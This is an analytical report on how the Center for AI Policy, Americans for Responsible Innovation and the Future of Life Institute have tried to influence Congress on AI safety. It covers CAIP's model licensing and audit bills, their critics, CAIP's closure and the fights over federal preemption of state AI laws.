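# AI safety advocacy in the US Congress: the Center for AI Policy, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute

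## How nonprofit groups try to influence Congress on AI

AI safety groups want Congress to pass laws that reduce the dangers of advanced AI, such as AI helping people build biological weapons or escaping its developers' control. AI companies lobby the same congressional offices, often for the opposite result. Three nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, have used rather different approaches to influence Congress.

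The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and Jason Green-Lowe later became its executive director. The group wrote model legislation, a full bill that members of Congress could adopt in whole or in part. It closed in 2025 for lack of money, as Kraus announced in its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

Former congressman Brad Carson and technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. They launched it publicly in March 2024 with *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*. ARI is still active, lobbying both parties and organising coalitions, especially against federal bans on state AI laws.

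Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry. FLI's *Our people* page lists Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. FLI is still active. It writes guides for congressional staff, compares policy proposals and pays for public campaigns.

### From an idea to a federal law

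Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a group with a proposal has to find a member willing to sponsor it. The proposal usually goes first to a staffer, who works for a member or committee and often covers technology alongside several unrelated subjects. If the staffer likes the idea and sees no major political downside, the member may agree to sponsor a bill and look for cosponsors, ideally in the other party. Some sponsors publish a discussion draft for comment before formally introducing the bill.

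The bill then goes to a committee, and most bills go no further. The chair decides which ones get a hearing and which get a markup, the session where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. After that, the majority's leaders decide whether it reaches the floor. A simple majority is enough in the House, but most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, which is why Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, calls cooperation across parties a crucial first step. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill unfinished at the end lapses, so its sponsor has to reintroduce it.

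### Where an outside group comes in

Meeting with congressional staff takes fewer resources than other ways of trying to influence Congress. CAIP held 406 meetings in under two years with an average of about six full-time staff. Green-Lowe described half-hour sessions roughly once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. He was raising money when he wrote this, but he acknowledged that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, since refusing is more awkward than listening. He also reported that legislative directors and committee lawyers kept meeting CAIP and sometimes asked for its advice, which is better evidence that they valued the meetings. One of the most common questions was what some other group thought of the policy. Offices mostly want to back bills that can pass, so a lobbyist who knows other groups'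 positions is useful to them.

Once a congressional office has drafted a bill, a group can propose edits. CAIP said that three offices accepted its changes, such as widening a safety office's powers or protecting its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe would not name the congressional offices because doing so would breach Washington etiquette. This makes influence hard to measure, since an accepted edit is probably the most direct effect a small group can have on a bill's text, and outsiders can almost never confirm it.

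Endorsements are public, which makes them easier to count. When a group endorses a bill, the sponsor can quote it. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of a bill on screening orders of synthetic DNA, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks. Green-Lowe thought this absurd, and argued that when nobody endorses such a bill, members conclude that experts do not see the risk as important. He may be right about how members react, but Kraus listed eight bills endorsed by CAIP that had not become law when the group closed, so an endorsement from a small organisation does not do much to help a bill pass.

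Nonprofit groups can also testify at hearings, though the committee chooses the witnesses. Carson testified before the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, at a hearing on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he cited the law as a warning and asked whether Congress would repeat its mistakes with AI.

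Groups also try to mobilize constituents, because members of Congress listen to people who can vote them out. In February 2025, CAIP brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staffers, and one congressman, Bill Foster, toured the exhibits for half an hour. FLI works on a larger scale. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) describes a campaign that could spend up to $8 million, starting in five states.

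### Bills that have to pass

A standalone AI bill has to pass every stage of the legislative process on its own. Groups therefore try to get their language into a bill that Congress will pass anyway. An opponent of the AI provision then has to remove it or vote against the whole bill.

These groups' preferred bill for AI proposals is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the military and has passed every year for more than six decades. An outside group can approach members of the armed services committees before markup, look for someone to offer a floor amendment, or press the negotiators who merge the House and Senate versions. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page has a public tracker of floor amendments to the 2027 bill, H.R. 8800. By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version,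 according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

Many organisations try to influence Congress through the defence bill. POGO, a government watchdog, sends Congress a list of recommendations for the bill and publishes an account of how they fared. CAIP submitted fifteen proposals for the 2026 defence and spending bills, and Green-Lowe said that several offices had invited them. This approach favours modest provisions with some link to defence. For example, Kraus credited the 2024 and 2025 defence acts with results that included a programme of tabletop exercises on cyber threats, a much more modest measure than a licensing system for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

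Budget reconciliation is a special procedure for tax and spending bills. It limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so the majority can pass a bill without votes from the other party. Congress does not have to pass such a bill, but when one party holds both chambers and the White House, its leaders usually treat passing it as essential. However, any senator can object to a provision that has no real effect on the budget, and if the objection holds, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. Opponents of AI regulation can also use reconciliation. In 2025 Republicans tried to use it to pass a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, and the Senate version relied on conditions attached to federal broadband money.

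### Tax status and lobbying disclosure

How a nonprofit may try to influence Congress depends partly on its tax category. Donors to a 501(c)(3) organisation, the ordinary type of charity, can deduct their gifts, but the charity can lobby only within limits. Under a formula that most charities can choose, it may use up to 20 percent of its first $500,000 in annual spending for lobbying, and smaller shares of spending above that, up to a total of $1 million a year. It may not support or oppose candidates. Fair-minded analysis of a bill generally does not legally count as lobbying if it does not urge readers to contact their representatives, so a charity such as FLI can write a good deal for congressional staff.

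A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without that ceiling and can back candidates, as long as electoral work is not its main activity. ARI has this status, as did CAIP, which endorsed two congressional candidates. Gifts to such groups are not tax-deductible, and private foundations face a penalty tax on money they earmark for lobbying, so the groups draw on a smaller pool of donors. ARI says its supporters include the Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities.

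Organisations that lobby above a modest threshold also have to register and file quarterly reports. The reports list total spending, the issues and often the bill numbers, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names. They do not show which members or staffers the lobbyists met, what they asked for, or whether anyone agreed. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying do not have to register as lobbyists. The disclosure law's definition of lobbying covers contact with officials, so most advertising aimed at voters falls outside it.

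FLI's lobbying reports leave out most of what it does. Its disclosed lobbying totaled about $450,000 through March 2026, according to the Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* page, which compiles the filings. In February 2026, FLI announced a campaign that could cost up to $8 million, almost eighteen times as much. The comparison is loose because the $8 million was a ceiling and the campaign covered state as well as federal rules.

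### Preemption

Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can do this whenever it acts within its powers. It can set a minimum standard and let states be stricter, or it can forbid states from adding their own requirements, which is the kind of preemption at issue in the dispute over AI.

Companies' main argument for federal preemption of state AI laws is that a developer sells the same model everywhere, so fifty sets of rules would multiply its legal work, and the strictest state may in effect set policy for the whole country. Many Republicans add that differing state rules would slow American firms in competition with China. State lawmakers answer that they have passed laws while Congress has not, and that they are the first to hear from people who get hurt. The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER*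 (2026), which 13 other organisations joined, makes a version of this argument in urging Democrats to disavow an endorsement from Leading the Future, an AI industry election fund, partly because the fund supports preemption that would wipe out state protections for children and teenagers.

Safety groups are in a more awkward position, because many of them want a national standard too. Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress because it can overrule state legislatures and rarely repeals its own laws. Most of these groups object to giving up state laws for a weak federal law or for nothing. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, takes a similar position, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would preempt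 state laws for three years in exchange for duties on frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Preemption is also what industry most wants from Congress, so it is the safety groups' best bargaining chip, and a group that helps to block it is partly holding out for stronger federal rules in return.

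### Congress and AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the House Oversight Committee that the country lacked the guardrails and laws it needed. Three and a half years later, Congress has still not passed a general AI safety law. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", and a bipartisan Senate group followed them with a policy roadmap in 2024. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises the roadmap for stressing funding over guardrails. A House task force produced a 273-page report. Neither document is binding. Congress did pass narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act against non-consensual intimate images online. Dozens of bills were pending by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to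 watch* (Bullis, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, illustrates how slowly this goes. They published a one-page framework in September 2023, and in spring 2025 Green-Lowe was still complaining that no legislation had followed. They introduced the bill, S. 2938, that September, after CAIP had closed. It would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to firm it up.

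The two senators demanded a vote in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that their products could threaten human survival. Two other proposals were competing for the Senate's attention that week: John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill and Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the danger a hoax.

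The election changed who sets the agenda. In an exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AI has since become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and his challenger Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, developer liability and a joint House-Senate committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting a caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan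 Caucus*.

Passing a bill will still be hard. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump keeps his veto. Reconciliation would remove the need for 60 votes, but Trump could still veto the bill. S. 2938 and all other unfinished bills from the old Congress will lapse in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

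## Drafting a complete bill: the Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

CAIP wanted to have a complete AI safety bill ready before Congress felt an urgent need for one. In spring 2023, warnings from the researcher Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others alarmed Congress, but AI safety groups had no concrete policy to offer, and Green-Lowe thought they wasted the opportunity. He expected the next opportunity to follow an AI disaster, much as the Dodd-Frank banking law followed the 2008 financial crisis. CAIP had hired him as its legislative director, and he kept writing its model legislation after he became executive director.

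The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) posted its first bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA), in March 2024. CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked the bill to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs. In April 2025, CAIP replaced RAAIA with a narrower bill, the Responsible AI Act (RAIA).

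### The 2024 bill

RAAIA would have created a federal agency to license the most dangerous AI systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *RTFB*, went through the text section by section. The president would appoint the agency's head, subject to Senate approval. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers:

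- **Low concern:** systems that used less than 10^24 FLOP in their final training run. The bill put no restrictions on these.
- **Medium concern:** systems at or above 10^24 FLOP, which had a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability. Developers would register a training plan in advance and test the system every month.
- **High concern:** systems with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier. Developers would need permits.
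- **Extremely high concern:** the agency would have 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to write the rules for deploying such systems.

The FLOP threshold determined only a system's initial classification. If a medium-concern system scored 80 percent on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, the developer would have to stop training and report to the agency, which would then treat the system as high-concern.

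A high-concern system needed four separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Each permit was narrow, so developers had to apply again if they wanted to add a feature missing from the training application or substantially changed the group of people using the model. For the training permit, applicants had to predict what the model would be able to do, explain how they would respond if they were wrong, and show how they would stop the model from escaping. For deployment, they needed a plan for shutting the model down and evidence that it was "robustly aligned", meaning it would reliably behave as intended.

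Three randomly chosen judges, assisted by private technical experts, would score each application within 60 days. They could approve it, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions such as outside audits or insurance. A company that lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. He argued that criminal courts allow appeals because their worst mistake is convicting an innocent person, whereas the worst mistake here would be approving a dangerous model, and the bill gave companies several chances to get that approval.

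The bill also made it easier to sue developers. They could be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, with an exception for honest errors, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour. People who lied on a permit application, defied an emergency order or knowingly trained a model after the agency had refused a permit faced 10 to 25 years in prison. Training without ever applying was only a misdemeanour, and Mowshowitz noted that this would give developers a reason not to apply.

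Finally, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI development.

### The 2025 rewrite

By April 2025 Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, and Green-Lowe described the new bill as more "Republican-friendly". It relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The Center for AI Policy (2025) explained at the bill's release that independent auditors would have to certify that a frontier model had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A small Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also chose independent audits for a bill in July 2026, according to the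 Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Green-Lowe argued that audits should be compulsory because evaluators have little bargaining power when audits are voluntary. A company can refuse an audit, rush it, or let the evaluator see only a preview version of the model. Under RAIA, a developer could not deploy without an audit. Private auditors might still be lenient with the companies they rely on for work, so the requirement's effectiveness would have depended heavily on whether a small office could recognise a bad audit. To help with this, the bill would have let the office hire technical staff quickly and pay them closer to market salaries.

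CAIP also narrowed the bill's scope. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and developers of AI for limited purposes. Wholesalers would have to report chip sales only if they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. Groups of victims could sue over an AI disaster only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) called RAIA something like the "minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. But Green-Lowe said that CAIP had made its proposals as strong as it could without losing its audience. When CAIP's staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence, congressional staffers gave them blank stares and soon ended the meeting. There is no particular reason to expect that the strongest proposal staffers will listen to would be enough to keep people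 safe. Green-Lowe more or less accepted this, and said he preferred some progress on a marginally helpful policy to none on the best one. He also thought that RAIA would make a later pause easier to enforce, since the government would already know who owned the chips.

### One training run under both bills

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs about $7 million.

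Under the 2024 bill, the run would go as follows:

1. The run is five times over the 10^24 line, so the model starts as medium-concern, assuming that it is not close to the frontier and has no known dangerous capability.
2. The company registers its training plan, including the model's purpose, the location and the maximum amount of compute.
3. It tests the model every month. If every score stays below 80 percent, it can finish training and release the model without a permit.
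4. Suppose that the model scores 82 percent on a listed benchmark in the third month. The company has to stop and report the result. It now needs permits for its hardware, the rest of the training run and the weights, and a panel has 60 days to decide on each application.
5. Before release, the company applies for a deployment permit. It may have paid for the whole run by then without knowing whether it will get one.

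Under the 2025 bill, the company needs no audit or permit if it spends less than $1 billion on training, regardless of its 82 percent score. At the same prices, $1 billion would buy about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 700 times the 2024 threshold.

The rewrite therefore removed nearly all of the burden on smaller developers, including the monthly tests that might have caught a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a fixed limit covers less each year. Green-Lowe answered this objection by quoting a clause that let the administrator update technical thresholds, including the definition of a "high-compute AI developer". The clause would help only if the administrator acted before someone trained such a model.

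### What the critics said

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means requiring government permission to speak or publish, which American courts usually reject. Mowshowitz replied that Cato objects to nearly everything in these terms, which may be true but does not answer the legal point. A better reply is that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, even if it protects algorithms and much of what people write with a model's help. Courts have also accepted some licensing of protected expression, such as films, when officials decide quickly and a judge can promptly review their decision. The 60-day limit and the right to go to court would have helped RAAIA meet these conditions. Duffield was too confident, though a court might well have struck down parts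 of the bill.

Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, objected to the severability clause, which sets out what happens if a court finds part of the law unconstitutional. Usually the rest of the law stays in force. Under RAAIA, courts were also supposed to amend the unconstitutional part so that it reduced security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Mittelsteadt took this to mean that AI was too scary for the Constitution to apply, which is hard to reconcile with the clause's explicit constitutional limit. Mowshowitz disliked the clause at first but came to think it was good law, because judges would have to preserve what Congress had intended. The clause might not have worked, because federal courts generally leave it to Congress to rewrite laws.

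Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, found a worse problem in the rulemaking section. If Congress rejects an agency's new rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again. Under RAAIA, a rule would have counted as different if at least one important threshold or consequence had changed by 20 percent. If Congress rejected a rule with a $10 million fine, the agency could presumably have issued it again with a $12 million fine. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill, conceded the point and wanted the provision removed.

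Chilson went further in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He said the administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months without anyone else's approval, and that buying or selling a single covered chip without the right form would be a crime. He also said the bill covered weather forecasting and would make open-source projects track their users.

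Green-Lowe called the article "deeply misleading". He said that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. That limit matters, but he was disputing only how long the power lasted, and two months is still a long time for one official to be able to halt an industry. He also said that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. Mowshowitz read it as letting their developers use a fast-track form of under two pages, which is a light burden but perhaps not quite an exemption. Green-Lowe's answer on open source was weaker. He pointed out that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators had to treat them fairly, but neither point shows that they would be spared from tracking users.

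Mowshowitz worried about official discretion too. The judges would consider an applicant's "reputation" and "willingness" to carry out its safety plans, so a company could follow every written rule and still be refused. He thought officials might use this to shut out newcomers or punish someone they disliked, such as Elon Musk. But he also thought a determined company could get around any fixed list of requirements. He never resolved this, and I doubt anyone drafting such a law could entirely avoid choosing between these risks.

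Mowshowitz was blunter about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The bill required regulators to weigh the benefits and risks of open weights and to make no automatic decisions. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot trace who uses them, prevent modifications or shut the model down, and the application for a deployment permit asked for plans to do all three. Mowshowitz concluded that no developer could honestly qualify for a permit for a high-concern model with open weights. He was happy with that result because he thought such models were unsafe, but it gave open-source developers good reason to distrust the bill's assurances.

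Not every reader wanted a weaker bill. Mowshowitz asked an acquaintance with political campaign experience to read it. The acquaintance called it "a very good v1" but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake, since an existing one could start enforcing the law sooner. CAIP kept a new office in the 2025 version, though a smaller one.

### What CAIP achieved in Congress

No member of Congress appears to have sponsored either bill. Chilson noted in 2024 that RAAIA had no sponsor, and when CAIP closed in 2025, Kraus listed RAIA as CAIP's own model legislation, separately from the bills members had introduced.

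CAIP's case for its influence therefore rests on its own counts of 406 meetings, three accepted edits and roughly a dozen endorsements. It also counted 20 events and 46 media mentions. Green-Lowe blamed the failure of the three edited bills on an unusually unproductive Congress.

CAIP may have influenced Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican it endorsed after he pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask about their voluntary security commitments, a much smaller step than a licensing law. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed some of the language in CAIP's survey of candidates, which suggests that someone in Kean's office had read the survey.

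CAIP was willing to accept less than the full bill. It invited offices to use any part of RAIA without crediting the group, and its 2025 Action Plan offered three smaller proposals, on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers. This was sensible, but it makes CAIP's influence even harder to trace, since an office that borrowed a paragraph had no reason to say so.

### Why CAIP closed

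In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed about $133,000 a month, or $1.6 million a year, to keep its ten-person team. Nearly all of the budget went to salaries and health insurance. Green-Lowe saw no good way to cut the budget, because two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and CAIP had more trouble finding staff than money. In 2025 its funding suddenly fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others turned it down. Green-Lowe still hoped for money from five sources, including FLI, but even generous grants from all five would barely have covered the year.

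Most of what outsiders know about the funders' reasons comes from CAIP's own staff. Green-Lowe said that donors eventually told him other groups were more cost-effective, but could not or would not say how they had measured this. At least one major donor tried to estimate how much good a law would do if it passed and how much closer the group had brought it to passing. Green-Lowe thought CAIP should do well by that standard, because its bill would do far more good than a modest one. But work on a law that would do ten times as much good is still less valuable if it adds only a twentieth as much to the law's chance of passing, and nobody has good estimates of either figure.

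He thought the departure of his co-founder, Thomas Larsen, in spring 2024 mattered more. He said that Larsen had lost interest mostly for private reasons and that funders read far too much into the departure.

A former CAIP researcher laid more of the blame on CAIP itself. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked some of the technical expertise it needed. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The researcher at first believed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but people who knew the funders said the problems were mostly specific to CAIP. Nobody in those conversations thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

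I find this account more convincing than Green-Lowe's, partly because it is an admission against the writer's own side. It also fits Green-Lowe's complaint that nobody gave him specific criticisms, since people often criticize an applicant more candidly to others than to the applicant. Open Philanthropy cannot have opposed all advocacy, because it had supported ARI, which had a larger budget and a more moderate agenda, but it may have been wary of a group that talked openly about catastrophe. A government relations professional who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that donors were also wary because press coverage linking them to AI safety groups had made federal policy work riskier for them.

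### Advocacy or research

Green-Lowe thought that CAIP's troubles were part of a wider mistake. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts, he estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. For an idea to become law, someone has to choose it, draft it as legislation and persuade staffers to read it, and by his count fewer than 60 people in the US were doing advocacy full-time. He argued that a 200th study of AI risk would add little when so few people were available to use it. He blamed the imbalance on funders who mostly employed academic researchers and judged applications too informally.

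The main counterargument is that failed research usually just wastes money, while bad advocacy can do lasting damage by turning AI safety into a partisan cause or leaving the country with a flawed law that is hard to repeal. The usual reply is that AI is becoming a political issue anyway, and that drafters can guard against a bad law by giving it an expiry date. I think this reply addresses the worry about partisanship better than the worry about bad laws. An expiry date limits how long a flawed law lasts, but RAAIA's 20 percent clause shows how easily a serious flaw can get into a bill that its supporters considered careful.

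It is also unclear how much money advocacy gets. The former CAIP researcher found that less than 2 percent of publicly reported AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. Because funders do not report every grant, the researcher gave a range of 1 to 15 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5 percent, or about $20 million of an estimated $800 million a year. But total spending could be from $400 million to $2 billion. At the extremes of both ranges, advocacy might get $4 million or $300 million a year.

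## Lobbying both parties and organising coalitions: Americans for Responsible Innovation

ARI hired people both parties already knew and took up issues that many other organisations cared about. Its biggest campaign, which began in spring 2025, has been against repeated attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

### Staff, agenda and money

Brad Carson, ARI's president, represented Oklahoma in the House as a Democrat. ARI had two registered lobbyists in 2024, Douglass Calidas and Satya Thallam. Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin, both Democrats at the time. Thallam had been a senior counselor in the White House budget office during Trump's first term and, before that, chief economist of a Senate committee.

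ARI's agenda is as broad as its staff. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* lists the priorities of ARI and similar groups as protecting children from dangerous models, AI-assisted crime, national security threats and the long-term risks of frontier models. ARI can therefore find something to discuss with almost any office, including one that worries about teenagers using chatbots but has never thought about AI-designed pathogens. The ten principles in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* include both regulating according to risk and maintaining America's lead. Carson also endorses bills that few companies would object to. In the Office of Sen. Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), he praised a bill supporting technical standards and test facilities because it would help the US stay ahead in AI.

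Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3 million over two years for ARI's general support. That is $1.5 million a year, nearly as much as CAIP's annual budget. ARI also lists Inclusive Abundance Action, Steve Newman and its two founders among its donors.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) disclosed $230,000 in lobbying expenses for the third quarter of 2024, about half of what FLI disclosed in all its filings through March 2026. If that quarter was typical, ARI was spending about $920,000 a year. Under the usual formula, a 501(c)(3) charity would need a total budget of roughly $15 million to lobby on that scale, so ARI's 501(c)(4) status matters a good deal. ARI's report describes most of the work only as issues related to the "responsible governance" of AI and other emerging technologies, but it names one specific item, the 2025 spending bill that covers the Commerce Department.

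### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium, which covered nearly all state laws on AI models or automated decision systems and set no federal rules to replace them.

ARI's press releases, mostly by Chris MacKenzie, describe its response. In early June it publicised a letter from 260 state lawmakers, from all 50 states and split almost evenly between the parties, as MacKenzie reported in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Republican members of Congress can ignore a Washington AI safety group more easily than Republican legislators from their own states who say that Congress is taking away their powers. The releases name state legislators as the letters' leaders, so it is unclear how many of the signatures ARI gathered itself.

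ARI also ran a petition with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, two groups that campaign against the power of large companies. The petition collected more than 25,000 signatures in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. Forty state attorneys general had already written to Congress in May.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove the moratorium. The result was less secure than the margin suggests. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' likenesses. She then backed out and joined Democrats in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Once the moratorium was clearly going to fail, even Ted Cruz, its main Senate backer, voted to remove it.

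### The defence bill

In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. ARI publicised another letter, from more than 290 state lawmakers, and kept a public tracker of politicians and other prominent people who opposed preemption. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* gives a party breakdown that adds up to only 280.

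Many others also opposed the proposal. The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025) called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for technology companies. On November 26, members of Congress wrote to the leaders of both chambers opposing the defence bill language and related proposals (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers sent their own letters, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*.

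MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025) reported that Scalise gave up on December 2. Carson said that the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back". So many groups opposed the measure that ARI's contribution to its defeat is hard to isolate.

### The executive order and the White House framework

Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which needed no vote in Congress. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

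An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days. But states may weaken their laws to avoid a fight. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since Colorado's politicians had been unhappy with the original law for some time.

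On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state AI laws. The proposal would have kept generally applicable laws and existing child privacy protections. It also urged Congress not to create new open-ended liability for harm to children. Carson called it "Mad Max for the AI industry" in MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, welcomed the proposal. Based on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity, CCIA had estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

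As the midterm campaign began, ARI also turned to the Democrats. With Public Citizen and Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, it petitioned the House Democratic AI Commission, which was expected to help write the party's AI platform. ARI's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* reports over 25,000 signatures, more than 3,000 of them from the districts of the commission's three co-chairs. That is a small share of the three districts, but it shows the co-chairs that some of their own voters are following the issue.

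### The Great American AI Act

Representative Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill. Representative Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), came out in June 2026 and offered much more in exchange for preemption than earlier attempts had.

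GAAIA would require large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Every six months, they would have to hire a licensed independent auditor to check whether they were following the plan. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal office with no regulatory powers, would get $100 million a year. It would license the auditors, write rules on their conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of bad ones. Unlike CAIP's 2025 bill, GAAIA did not require developers to pass an audit before releasing a model.

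In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan said states would keep control over how people use and deploy AI, including in cases of discrimination, deception and harm to consumers, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

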